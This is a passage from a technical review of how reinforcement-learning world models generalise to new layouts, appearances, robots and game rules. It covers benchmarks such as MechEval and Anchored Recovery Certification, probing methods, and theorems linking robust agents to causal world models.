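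| Training setting | One fixed layout | Five fixed layouts | Evenly spread panels | Independently placed panels | Ten panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed layout | 99.5 | 89.5 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 54.5 |
| Five fixed layouts | 88.0 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 55.5 |
| Evenly spread panels | 97.0 | 96.5 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.0 |
| Independently placed panels | 91.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 |

Training on five layouts was enough for a policy to work nearly as well with randomly placed panels as in those five layouts. With ten panels, however, that policy did no better than one trained on a single layout. Continuously varying the layout during training helped with ten panels, though even the best policy crashed in 27% of flights. The difference between the two kinds of random placement (72% and 67%) is within the uncertainty from 200 flights, and Zanatta and colleagues compared only one trained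 policy per setting.

The training settings ranked differently by prediction error than by policy success. In tests with independently placed panels, the squared error of imagined depth images was 3.07 for the model trained on one layout and 3.56 for the model trained on five, yet the policy from five layouts succeeded more often (90% against 75%). The model trained on independently placed panels had the lowest error, 1.47, but the most successful policies came from training on evenly spread panels. Zanatta and colleagues measured the errors before policy training, which changed the models further, so the errors and success rates do not come from exactly the same models.

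Zanatta and colleagues then flew all four policies on a real quadrotor without retraining. In a straight corridor with five panels, every policy succeeded in all three of its flights. In an L-shaped corridor with industrial objects, the policy trained on one fixed layout failed all three times, while the others succeeded all three times. Three flights per policy are few, but the pattern matches the simulation results. The L-shaped corridor also differed in several ways, so it's unclear whether its shape or the objects caused the failures.

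Some of these models could also predict a new place well enough for a quadrotor to fly through it with only intermittent sensor input. In a real corridor with five obstacles, the quadrotor alternated between 2.5 seconds of sensor input and 5 seconds of flying on position and depth predicted by the model. It covered 24.7 metres without a collision, about three-quarters of that distance without sensor input. The prediction error rose from 0.030 in the first half-second without sensors to 0.048 after five seconds, and fell again when sensing resumed. The corridor had the same kinds of surface as the simulated room, which probably helped.

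### New maze layouts

The best results on new layouts come from mazes. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained on 5, 10, 20 or 40 maze layouts, always with one million transitions in total, so that only the variety of layouts changed. Each maze is a 4 × 4 grid of open cells and walls, in which the agent steers a point by accelerating it. The agent observes the point's velocity and an overhead image of the whole maze. All training data came from random actions, and the test used 40 held-out layouts.

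Sobal and colleagues' method, PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model), encodes the picture, predicts future latent states, and searches for actions that bring the predicted state close to the encoded goal. They compared it with five model-free methods. In a single fixed maze, all six succeeded at least 97% of the time. Only PLDM succeeded reliably in new mazes, even when trained on just five layouts. The model-free methods did worse as the number of cells that differed between the test maze and the nearest training maze grew, while PLDM did not.

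PLDM's design probably explains much of this success. Its encoder turns the picture into a 26 × 26 map, and its transition model updates each point on that map mainly from the 7 × 7 area around it, using the same rule everywhere. What it learns about hitting a wall in one corner therefore applies in every other corner, and a new maze is largely a new arrangement of familiar local situations. The model also has only about 54,000 parameters, so it has little room to store layouts. The MMBench2 encoder, by contrast, has to represent scenes from 200 tasks, and it redrew the unseen maze with familiar walls. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the comparison suggests that giving a model a picture of the walls helps only if the encoder preserves them.

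The same study reports a failure that training on more layouts would not fix. In a separate environment, two rooms share a wall with one door, both in fixed positions. Sobal and colleagues removed every trajectory that passed through the door, then asked the agent to reach goals in the other room. PLDM's success rate fell from 80% to 34%, even though the data covered both rooms. This is close to a level 3 test, because the layout was familiar but the training data lacked the necessary movements. PLDM used a different transition model here, which compresses the whole scene into a single list of numbers, so it could not reuse local rules in the same way. A model-free method called HILP, which learns how many steps apart two states are, still reached every goal. The other four model-free methods succeeded at most 26% of the time.

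*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) evaluated PLDM in larger mazes, training on 25 layouts of a 10 × 10 grid and testing on 20 others. With PLDM's ordinary planner, success fell from 100% on the shortest tasks to 84% on longer ones and 44% on the longest. A hierarchical planner, which searches at two time scales, achieved 100%, 95% and 83%.

The perfect score on short tasks shows that PLDM can act correctly in new mazes, although those tasks may require few detours around walls. The improvement from hierarchical planning suggests that much of the failure on long tasks came from long rollouts or a difficult search, rather than from misrepresenting the walls. Running both planners with the true simulator would separate the effects of long rollouts from those of search difficulty.

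### New colours, textures and weather

A common proposal for making encoders more general is to use one already trained on millions of varied images. The two main studies of this idea in model-based reinforcement learning seem to contradict each other. Both are level 4 tests that mostly change the appearance of the scene.

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a range of pretrained encoders to DreamerV3 and several of them to TD-MPC2. The encoders included CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Schneider and colleagues kept the encoders' weights fixed and trained only a simple layer on top. They varied features such as the colours, sizes and combinations of objects across ten control, robot-arm and navigation tasks,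 and typically held out 20% of the variations for testing. Most pretrained encoders did no better on the held-out variations than an encoder trained from scratch with the rest of the agent, and many did worse.

To find out why, they compared the world models' predictions on a pendulum task. The agents' performance across tasks correlated only weakly with the error in predicted states (−0.22) and more strongly with the error in predicted rewards (−0.66). Encoders trained from scratch separated high-reward from low-reward states more clearly. An encoder can therefore describe images well in general and still make the reward hard to predict, which is another case of objective mismatch.

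Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, repeated part of this experiment with DreamerV3 and then made the test harder. In their first task, a robot arm picks up household objects from a table. With unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar positions, the encoder trained from scratch again did best, and the agents lost only 4.7% of their return on average.

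They then also changed the table from light to dark wood. The return of the agent with the encoder trained from scratch fell by 106%, which means that it did slightly worse than random actions, and its camera tended to turn away from the table. An agent with DINOv2 lost only 28% when Jones and colleagues had retrained just the last quarter of the encoder's layers. In a driving task, where all training took place in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness had a similar effect:

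| Encoder in the driving task | Loss of return, milder weather change | Loss of return, severe weather change |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 79% | 87% |
| DINOv2, weights fixed | 6% | 33% |

The two studies agree where their tests overlap. An encoder trained from scratch can learn which differences don't matter when colours and objects vary during training. If the table always has the same texture, however, the encoder can rely on that texture without increasing its training loss. A pretrained encoder has already learned from images with many textures and kinds of lighting, so its output changes less when these change. The results therefore differ mainly because of which factors varied in training, and less because of the size of the change.

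Size alone does not explain the advantage of pretrained encoders either. DINOv2 and CLIP are larger than the encoder trained from scratch, but both also failed on the dark table after Jones and colleagues retrained all of their layers. The retrained encoders were much worse at classifying ordinary photographs, which showed that they had lost much of what they had learned before. Jones and colleagues trained only three agents per encoder. They measured returns, so they did not show how much the world model's predictions deteriorated. They also tested only changes in appearance, not in hidden factors such as an object's mass.

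### New game levels, robot tasks and robot bodies

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested MuZero on unseen levels of the Procgen games. Planning, more varied training levels, and additional objectives that do not depend on reward improved its results, and together they gave the best generalisation on Procgen at the time. The additional objectives encourage the latent state to keep information that MuZero's usual training lets it discard.

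The same three things did not always help on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. A new Meta-World task can require an unfamiliar interaction, such as opening a drawer after training on pushing a block, whereas a new Procgen level rearranges a familiar game. The results on PLDM's mazes and the ten MMBench2 tasks show the same contrast, although the methods are very different.

A world model can transfer to a new robot when it receives some data from that robot. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, trained a world model called TrajWorld on 1.3 million trajectories from 80 simulated environments. TrajWorld predicts sensor readings, such as joint angles and speeds, instead of images. They then fine-tuned it on recordings from three environments outside that collection: a running "half-cheetah", a one-legged hopper and a two-legged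 walker. Each environment had five datasets from policies of different skill. They fine-tuned on one dataset at a time and tested on all five, so most of the comparisons are level 3 tests inside a new environment.

Pre-training on the 80 environments reduced TrajWorld's average prediction error on 12 of the 15 fine-tuning datasets. But a simpler network did worse with the same pre-training than when trained from scratch. The simpler network receives all sensor readings as one fixed-length list padded with zeros, so the same position may hold a knee angle for one robot and a speed for another. TrajWorld treats each reading as a separate item and infers from recent history how the readings affect one another. More varied data therefore helped only when the architecture could relate one robot's sensors to another's.

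Variety also seemed to matter more than quantity. In a harder version of the test, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned only on expert recordings and tested on data from all five policies:

| Data used before fine-tuning | Approximate steps | Prediction error relative to no earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings from 5 environments | 26 million | 0.81 |
| 1% of the full collection | 7 million | 0.73 |
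| 10% of the full collection | 72 million | 0.69 |
| Full collection | 719 million | 0.68 |

The 1% sample had about a quarter as many steps as the expert recordings but helped more. It included more environments and more kinds of policy, so the experiment does not show which of the two made the difference. Using a hundred times as much data from the same collection reduced the error only from 0.73 to 0.68.

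Better predictions did not guarantee better planning here either. Planning with TrajWorld clearly improved on the starting policy for the hopper and the walker but had little effect for the half-cheetah. Another transformer predicted better after training on the 80 environments, but planning with it became worse.

These results are more encouraging than those on the ten MMBench2 tasks, but the test was easier in two ways. Sensor readings need no image encoder, which was the main source of error on MMBench2, and TrajWorld was fine-tuned on data from each new robot. The held-out robots were probably not completely unfamiliar either, because the collection includes environments from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated tasks with its own cheetah, hopper and walker.

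## Telling memorised transitions from learned rules

A world model that predicts well in a new maze may still rely on a table of local patterns instead of a rule. Two methods published in November 2026 are meant to show which one a model uses. MechEval measures how quickly a model learns each rule of an unfamiliar game and whether it can then predict transitions it has not seen. Anchored Recovery Certification compares a model of a pendulum with a memoriser, then alters the model's latent state and checks whether its predictions change as the real motion would.

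### The ARC-AGI-3 games

MechEval uses games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of how efficiently people and AI systems learn something unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last action. The grid changes only when the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do and also what the goal is. Reaching the goal opens the next level, which applies the same rules to a new layout. (These game levels are unrelated to the five levels of test.)

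The foundation has published 25 games and keeps another 110 private. The designers tried to avoid anything resembling existing games, so that players could not reuse old solutions. They also considered two of their own games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs.

The best AI systems can now play these games well. In March 2026, the highest score was 0.5%, on a scale that compares the number of actions with a human player's. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. It wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation. MechEval has the narrower purpose of measuring how much experience a next-frame prediction network needs to learn each rule.

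### Scoring each rule separately

A rule, which Onoda and colleagues call a mechanic, has a condition and an effect. For example, a certain kind of tile may rotate any object placed on it. They found the code for each rule in the published game programs, replayed 279 recordings of human players, and logged when each rule applied and which cells it changed. This gave 69 rules in 20 games. In 31 of the rules, a key or click directly changes an object. Another 21 are counters, such as a bar that shrinks at every step. Most of the rest follow from another change or from contact between objects. They left out rules that apply only once or twice in a typical recording, such as picking up the only key, because there is no later occurrence to test.

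Because copying the last frame gets 98.8% of cells right, MechEval counts only the cells that change. But an average over all of these cells would mostly reflect how well a model predicts common rules. Suppose the player moves 200 times and a piece rotates 5 times, with 50 cells changing each time. A model that predicts every move correctly but no rotations would score 97.6%.

MechEval therefore scores each rule separately, by the share of the cells changed by that rule that the model predicts correctly. Each step at which a rule applies is an exposure to it, numbered from 0. Let āₘ(j) be the average score for rule m at exposure j across recordings. The learning curve area is the running average of these scores,

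LCAₘ@k = (1/(k + 1)) Σ āₘ(j), summed over j from 0 to k.

A rule reaches the criterion at the first exposure from which this running average stays at or above 70%. Early mistakes can delay this for many exposures. If the model gets the first three exposures wrong and every later one right, the rule reaches the criterion only at the tenth. In general, a model that gets the first n exposures wrong and the rest right needs about n/0.3 exposures in total.

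### How quickly WARC learns

Onoda and colleagues built WARC, a transformer world model with 35 million parameters that predicts the next frame from the last three frames and actions. They pretrained it on recordings of 16 or 17 games and tested it on games outside that set. During the test, WARC predicts each transition before training on it, then takes 20 small training steps on a mixture of that recording's recent and older transitions.

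The table compares WARC with some of its variants and competitors. All values are percentages, and the last column is the share of unchanged cells that the model predicts will change.

| | LCA@10 | LCA@100 | Rules that never reach the criterion | False edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARC | 53.1 | 73.8 | 31.4 | 0.11 |
| WARC, frozen after pretraining | 17.5 | 18.4 | 95.7 | 0.11 |
| WARC without pretraining | 16.4 | 36.8 | 75.8 | 1.15 |
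| Memoriser | 24.7 | 34.4 | 85.5 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a language model | 31.1 | 46.7 | 73.9 | 0.31 |
| DreamerV3, updated during the test | 22.2 | 27.1 | 98.6 | 3.07 |

WARC brought 62% of the rules to the criterion within 100 exposures, and half of them within 36. If it had learned each rule all at once, 36 exposures would mean about 11 failures followed by correct predictions. Only one rule in five reached the criterion within ten exposures. The frozen model failed on 66 of the 69 rules. This is to be expected because a new game is a level 5 test (changed rules) and the frozen model can't learn from it.

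Averaging across recordings makes learning look somewhat faster than it is in a single game. When Onoda and colleagues calculated the curve for each recording separately, WARC's LCA@100 fell from 73.8% to 63.2% but stayed well above every alternative's.

Updating the weights during the test was not enough by itself. DreamerV3 received the same number of updates but wrongly changed about 124 cells per step, more than twice the number that really change. AdaJEPA, a model that predicts latent states, also did badly, with an LCA@100 of 22%. Its errors came mainly from the predicted latent states, since decoding the latent state of the true next frame gave 80%. In Hansen and Wang's model, most errors came from the encoder and decoder instead.

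In a separate experiment with a variant of WARC, pretraining on 20 games with a few recordings each generally led to fewer errors after adaptation than pretraining on a similar number of transitions from fewer games with more recordings each. This result agrees with TrajWorld's results on robot data, but it comes from only one pretraining run per dataset and five test games.

### Whether WARC only looks transitions up

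The memoriser looks up each cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood among the earlier transitions of the current recording and predicts the colour that most often followed. It meets the criterion on only a few rules, most of which are counters. Enlarging the neighbourhood to 5 × 5 raised its accuracy by less than two points.

WARC's large lead over this memoriser depends on pretraining. Without pretraining, WARC had an LCA@100 of 36.8%, against the memoriser's 34.4%, and did worse than the memoriser over the first ten exposures. Because the memoriser could not use recordings of other games, the pretrained model's lead doesn't show how much of its learning within a game goes beyond lookup.

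Onoda and colleagues then chose 32 rules to withhold from training, each of which applied at least five times but in no more than a quarter of the transitions. For each one, they kept every transition involving the rule out of WARC's replay buffer and left the number of updates unchanged. On the withheld rules, WARC did about as well as the frozen model, so it needed examples of the rule itself to improve, and getting used to the game's appearance or controls was not enough. A model that memorised transitions would also need those examples, so this control doesn't show whether WARC had memorised transitions or learned the rule.

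A more direct test separates transitions the model has seen from those it has not. Onoda and colleagues trained WARC on the first game level in one recording, stopped updating it after a certain number of exposures to a rule, and tested it on other people's recordings of the same game. A key press counted as seen if the training recording included that key press with the object in the same position. A click counted as seen if the player in the training recording had clicked that object in the same cell. Accuracy on both seen and unseen transitions rose with the number of exposures. Compared with unseen transitions in the first game level, accuracy on the next game level (a level 4 test) was slightly lower for key presses and much lower for clicks.

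They also let WARC keep learning through each recording and sorted its predictions by what was new. The table gives LCA@100 in percent, leaving out the first exposure:

| | Seen before | New position or cell | New direction or object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 96.2 | 90.4 | 71.4 |
| Clicks | 72.9 | 52.8 | 34.3 |

WARC can therefore apply a known movement at a new position almost as well as at an old one. It is less reliable when the player moves in a new direction, and least reliable when the player clicks on a new object. Its 71.4% accuracy on moves in new directions is still good evidence that it does more than look up transitions, because the memoriser predicted almost none of those moves.

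Some of this ability to generalise to new directions comes from Onoda and colleagues' assumption that the movement keys work symmetrically. WARC also trains on rotated copies of each transition, with the keys relabelled to match, so a recorded move upwards becomes an example of a move to the right. Accuracy was 24.9 points lower in new directions than on repeated moves, and this gap grew to 34.7 points when the model was trained without the rotated copies.

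Once WARC has learned how an object moves, it tends to predict the same movement the first time a wall is in the way, so the object passes through the wall in its prediction. It has learned the effect of the key but not the condition that the way must be clear. On these first blocked moves, WARC correctly left unchanged only 58% of the cells that should have stayed the same, compared with 89% for the frozen model. It caught up with the frozen model after five or more blocked moves of the same kind. MechEval doesn't count a blocked move as an exposure to the movement rule, so a model can reach the criterion without having learned when the rule doesn't apply.

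MechEval also scores predictions only for actions that human players took, so it cannot detect a model's errors about actions that no player tried. Onoda and colleagues did use WARC to guide exploration, but in a separate experiment. The games are deterministic and show nearly everything on the screen, so WARC may not learn as quickly on a robot, whose sensors are noisy and whose surroundings are partly hidden.

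### Anchored Recovery Certification

Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, developed Anchored Recovery Certification for environments with known equations of motion. They abbreviate the name to ARC, but the method has nothing to do with ARC-AGI. They trained TD-MPC2 to swing up a simulated pendulum, whose angle θ obeys

θ″ = −ω² sin θ − γθ′ + κu.

The three terms are gravity, damping and the push u that the agent applies. A fixed random network converts the pendulum's state from 3 numbers into 32, which TD-MPC2 receives as its observation. Francisco and colleagues fitted a linear map from TD-MPC2's latent state back to those 32 numbers so that they could compare its rollouts with the true observations.

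They measure the difference between a predicted and a true trajectory with the discrete Fréchet distance. One can picture a person walking along one trajectory and a dog along the other. Each can go at its own pace or pause, but neither can turn back. The distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. The score is

score = 1 − Σ d_F(predicted, true) / Σ maxₜ ‖trueₜ − true₀‖,

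where d_F is the Fréchet distance and both sums run over the test segments. The denominator is the error of a model that predicts no motion. A perfect model therefore scores 1, predicting no motion scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

The "anchors" are the two ends of this scale. The upper one is the true simulator, and the lower one is the best of four simple alternatives: a memoriser that repeatedly retrieves the nearest stored observation, a second memoriser that searches in a compressed space, an untrained copy of TD-MPC2, and a model that always predicts no motion. The table shows results for the baseline version of TD-MPC2, averaged over five trained copies. The last column comes from a separate intervention test.

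| Steps | TD-MPC2 score | Memoriser score | Error in response to an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 1.61 |
| 25 | −0.01 | −0.61 | 2.09 |

Francisco and colleagues repeated the comparison with six other settings of rollout length, latent size and data augmentation. After correction for the number of tests, TD-MPC2 was significantly better than the best alternative in six of the seven versions at 10 steps, in two at 5 steps and in none at 25. At 25 steps the memoriser scored far below zero, so the best alternative was to predict no motion, and the baseline TD-MPC2 did no better than that.

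The advantage at 10 steps is weaker evidence against memorisation than it appears, because the memoriser could search only a quarter of the replay buffer. The test segments came from the other three-quarters, on which TD-MPC2 had presumably trained, so for the model this would be closer to a level 1 test. A fairer comparison would give both the same training data and test them on new trajectories.

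For comparison, Francisco and colleagues also scored simulators with the right equation but the wrong constants. With the largest changes, which altered the gravity term by a factor of up to 2.7 and the other two terms by up to 1.6, the simulators scored 0.59 at 10 steps, about the same as TD-MPC2. They caution that equal scores do not mean the model recovered an equal share of the dynamics. But the comparison indicates how much error a score near 0.6 allows.

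### Changing the latent state

In the intervention test, Francisco and colleagues replaced part of TD-MPC2's latent state with the corresponding part from another pendulum state. They then let the model predict what would follow and compared the change in its prediction, Δŷ, with the change in the simulator, Δy:

relative error = ‖Δŷ − Δy‖ / (‖Δy‖ + δ),

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A model that doesn't respond at all has an error of about 1. At 10 and 25 steps, the average error was above 1 in all seven versions, so predicting no response would have been more accurate.

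A relative error above 1 can mean that the model overreacts or that it responds in the wrong direction. If the pendulum should move 10 degrees further to the right and the model predicts 26 degrees, the error is 1.6. If it predicts 10 degrees to the left, the error is 2. The averages do not distinguish between these cases.

The interventions also used states with unusually high speeds, unlike any in the training data. Some of the error may therefore come from gaps in the training data, and a model that fails this test could still correctly predict interventions on familiar states. The linear map may add to the error, since it can be inaccurate when the latent state represents the pendulum nonlinearly.

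The trajectory score has the opposite weakness, because the Fréchet distance doesn't penalise errors in timing. A model that predicts the right sequence of pendulum states a little too early or too late can still score well, but an agent that uses those predictions to time its pushes may fail. These results also all come from one simple task and one type of world model, so they don't show how often world models memorise.

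### What probes can and cannot show

Francisco and colleagues followed up on studies that use probes to look for the state of the environment inside a world model. A probe is a small model trained to predict a known quantity, such as the position of a ball, from the latent state. The world model's own weights stay fixed.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS, introduced in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), turns images into discrete tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next ones. DIAMOND generates the next image by removing noise. Zhang scored the probes with R², where 1 is a perfect reading and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

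In Breakout, a linear probe could read the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. Probes on raw pixels or an untrained network gave negative values, so training made the ball's position easier to read. Probes for the paddle's position reached an R² above 0.99 in both models, but this is less informative because probes on raw pixels did almost as well. Even the ball result is weak evidence of learned prediction, because in IRIS the part that compresses single images already had an R² of 0.83, and the transformer that predicts the future added only 0.02.

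Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses this information. Shifting its latent state in the direction that the probe associates with the ball or paddle changed the predicted tokens, and larger shifts changed them more (a correlation of at least 0.96). The latent state therefore causally affects the predictions, but Zhang measured only how much they changed, not whether the ball appeared in the right new place or bounced correctly afterwards. Large shifts in many other directions might also change the predictions, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions.

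A probe can succeed even when the dynamics are completely wrong. Suppose an encoder records a pendulum's exact angle and speed, but the transition model predicts that the pendulum never moves. A probe applied to encoded observations would be perfect, because it never uses the transition model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this in CartPole, a task where a cart must swing up and balance a pole. They gave a planner the true simulator and added noise to its transitions. The probes kept an R² of 1 while the planner's reward fell.

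They propose two conditions for a faithful world model. First, different real states must have different latent states, so that no information is lost. Second, if h is the encoder and f̂ the transition model, predicting from the encoded state must give the same result as acting in the real environment and encoding what follows:

f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁, where zₜ and zₜ₊₁ come from applying h to the real observations.

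A probe checks only the first condition. To check the second, they run the model forward and calculate the R² between its predicted latent states and the encoded real states, which they call latent rollout consistency. This measure has to be used with a probe, because an encoder that discards most of the state can produce latent states that are easy to predict.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied both checks to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, a model without a decoder introduced in *LeWorldModel* (2026). They used trajectories from random actions in three simple control tasks. In CartPole with camera images, TD-MPC2's consistency after ten steps was only 30%, although its agent could solve the task. When they removed its reward, value and policy networks and planned with the transition model alone, the reward dropped sharply, because those networks had been compensating for inaccurate dynamics.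 LeWM's consistency at ten steps was 97%, but it still failed the task, which requires planning much further ahead.

The probes partly explained the failure. They usually recovered positions from the latent states with little error, but velocities less accurately, especially in models trained on images. Probing only positions would miss this problem. Supplying the true velocities at the start raised TD-MPC2's ten-step consistency in CartPole from 30% to 81%.

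Low consistency can also occur when the transition rule is correct. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider kept the simulator's transitions exact and slightly corrupted the encoder, consistency collapsed over long rollouts because small errors in the starting state grew with each step. The reward could still stay high.

One improvement is to apply probes to predicted latent states instead of encoded observations. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) did this with four world models, and in all of them the physical state became harder to read as the rollout grew longer. But readable predictions can still be wrong. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), predicted latent states decoded into clear images that showed the agent and the main features of the scene, even though planning with them often failed. Checking only that the images are clear and contain these features would not detect an agent on the wrong side of a wall.

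*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) defends linear probes by arguing that a model which predicts physical changes accurately must represent them in a way that a linear probe can approximately read. If so, a failed probe is evidence of poor predictions or strongly nonlinear dynamics. A successful probe doesn't show that a model predicts well, since the noisy CartPole simulator had perfectly readable states but made poor predictions.

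*LeWorldModel* adds a test of surprise, which compares the model's prediction error on normal sequences with its error when something impossible happens. The error rose significantly when an object teleported, but not when it changed colour. This suggests that the model is more sensitive to position than to appearance. But a model that had only memorised its training transitions could also pass this test, because none of them would show an object jumping across the scene.

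## Causal structure or correlation: what can be proved and what tests have found

A world model that generalises beyond memorised transitions may still have learned a correlation instead of a cause. Suppose a gate in recordings from a maze is usually open when a light beside it is on. A model that predicts the gate from the light will do well on new recordings whether the light controls the gate, the gate controls the light, or a hidden timer controls both. Which of these is true matters only when someone changes the light or the gate from outside, for example by taping the light's switch on.

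### Recorded actions and chosen actions

Training fits a world model to P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state was s′ when the recordings show action a in state s. A planner needs P(s′ | s, do(a)), the probability of s′ if the agent takes action a regardless of what would normally have led to that action. The two probabilities differ when there is confounding, meaning that something missing from s influences both the action and the outcome.

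For example, a person steers a robot through a building where half the doors are locked. The person has a separate screen that shows which ones, but the recordings contain only the robot's camera images, in which all doors look alike. The person pushes 90% of the unlocked doors and, by mistake, 10% of the locked ones. For 100 doors, that gives:

| | Pushed | Not pushed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unlocked doors | 45 | 5 |
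| 50 locked doors | 5 | 45 |

Of the 50 doors that the person pushed, 45 opened, so a model trained on the recordings learns that P(opens | push) = 0.9. If the robot later pushes every door, only half will open, so P(opens | do(push)) = 0.5. If the robot could instead take a detour that works 70% of the time, a planner using this model would still choose the door, and the robot would get through 50% of the time instead of 70%. More recordings of the same person would not correct the model, because 90% of the doors that person pushes do open.

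Random actions do correct it. If the robot decides by coin toss whether to push each door, it pushes about 25 unlocked and 25 locked doors, and about half of them open. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, give the general condition. The recorded probability equals the do-probability if the actions were random or, more generally, if no unmeasured variable influences both the action and the outcome once the state is known. Each action must also have some chance of occurring in each state, so the condition fails at the junction where the behaviour policy always turns left.

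An agent that collects its own data usually meets the condition on unmeasured variables if its world model receives everything its policy used. The risk is greater with recordings of people, or of other agents that had more information. This problem differs from policy confounding, in which a network discards information it observed.

Videos without recorded actions provide even less information. Kim states as a proposition that predicting observed transitions is not enough to determine what would happen under other actions, unless training adds interventions or further assumptions.

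### What random actions leave undetermined

Random actions show how an action changes the next state as a whole, but not how the parts of that state depend on one another. Suppose that after every action, the light is on and the gate open with probability 45%, the light is off and the gate closed with probability 45%, and each mismatch has probability 5%. The light might come on half the time, with the gate matching it in 90% of cases, or the gate might open half the time, with the light matching it in 90% of cases. Both explanations give the same transition function, and therefore the same predictions for any sequence of actions.

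They differ once someone tapes the switch so that the light stays on. The gate will then be open 90% of the time if the light controls the gate, but only 50% of the time if the gate controls the light. A maze with a taped switch is a held-out configuration, and no number of random actions in the original mazes can show which prediction is right. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) likewise note in *General agents need world models* that, for any two variables in the same time step, almost every transition function is compatible with causation in either direction.

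More informative data can settle the causal direction. If the gate takes one step to respond, the light at one step predicts the gate at the next, which indicates the direction as long as no hidden timer drives both. If one of the agent's actions operates the light, using that action at random is an intervention on the light. Training mazes with broken lights would also help. A designer can instead build the correct causal graph into the model. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), this helped when part of the state was hidden or the layout changed, but not in general when the agents observed everything.

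### What an agent must know to adapt to changes

If an agent adapts to changes like the taped switch, its behaviour must reflect the causal structure. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a precise version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences and specifies the probability of each value of a variable given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision and receives a utility, which serves as the reward.

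The environment can change through local interventions. A local intervention changes one variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as fixing the light at "on", moving an object two cells to the right, or swapping "open" and "closed". A mixture applies one of several interventions at random, with known probabilities. The agent is told which mixture is in force and must choose a good policy without further training. Agents that must work out the change for themselves face a harder task, so they need at least the same knowledge.

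Let Σ be the set of all mixtures of local interventions, and π*_σ the optimal policy under mixture σ. The theorem says that the collection

{π*_σ : σ in Σ}

determines the arrows and probabilities of the whole causal network upstream of the utility. This includes variables that the agent never observes. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- **The task is unmediated.** The decision affects the utility directly, without changing any other variable that affects it. Classifying an image is an example, since the chosen label does not alter the image.
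- **The environment matters.** No single policy is optimal for every possible distribution of the environment's variables.

The theorem also excludes rare coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely the utility varies but never its average.

The proof reconstructs the network from the agent's choices. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through a small example whose numbers fit a guessing game. An agent bets on whether a hidden gate is open or closed, and earns 1 if it is right. The gate is closed 70% of the time when a lever is held up and 10% of the time when the lever is held down. An experimenter knows the reward rule but not these percentages.

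The experimenter tells the agent that, with probability q, someone will hold the lever up, and otherwise someone will force the gate open. The gate is then closed with probability 0.7q, so the agent should bet on "closed" when 0.7q is greater than 0.5, which means when q is greater than 5/7. By asking for bets at many values of q, the experimenter finds that the agent switches at 5/7, and calculates

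P(closed | do(lever up)) = 0.5 / (5/7) = 0.7.

In a second series, someone holds the lever down with probability q and otherwise forces the gate closed. The agent now switches at q = 5/9, which gives a probability of 0.1. Since 0.7 and 0.1 differ, the lever must influence the gate. The full proof continues in the same way, from the direct causes of the utility to their causes.

The reconstruction also works approximately for an imperfect agent. If the agent always comes within δ of the best expected utility, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ, as long as δ is small. In the guessing game, if δ is 0.05, the agent could switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so the experimenter's estimate would lie between 0.67 and 0.74 instead of exactly 0.7. The experimenter may also miss some weak causal links.

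Richens and Everitt also prove the converse: a correct causal network is enough to find the optimal policy after any of these changes.

The theorem limits what training data can guarantee. Suppose the robot can go through the gate or take the detour, which works 70% of the time. With the light taped on, the gate works 90% of the time if the light controls it and 50% if it does not, so the robot should take the gate only in the first case. The original mazes produce identical data in both cases, so no training method can guarantee the right choice from that data alone, however large the network. Richens and Everitt describe such transfer problems as containing "a hidden causal discovery problem".

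### When actions change the environment

The assumption of an unmediated task excludes most of reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions change the state and the state determines later rewards. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to hold without this assumption. Ceriscioli and Mohan proved an extension to mediated tasks in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025) and showed how to apply it to sequences of decisions in partially observable environments.

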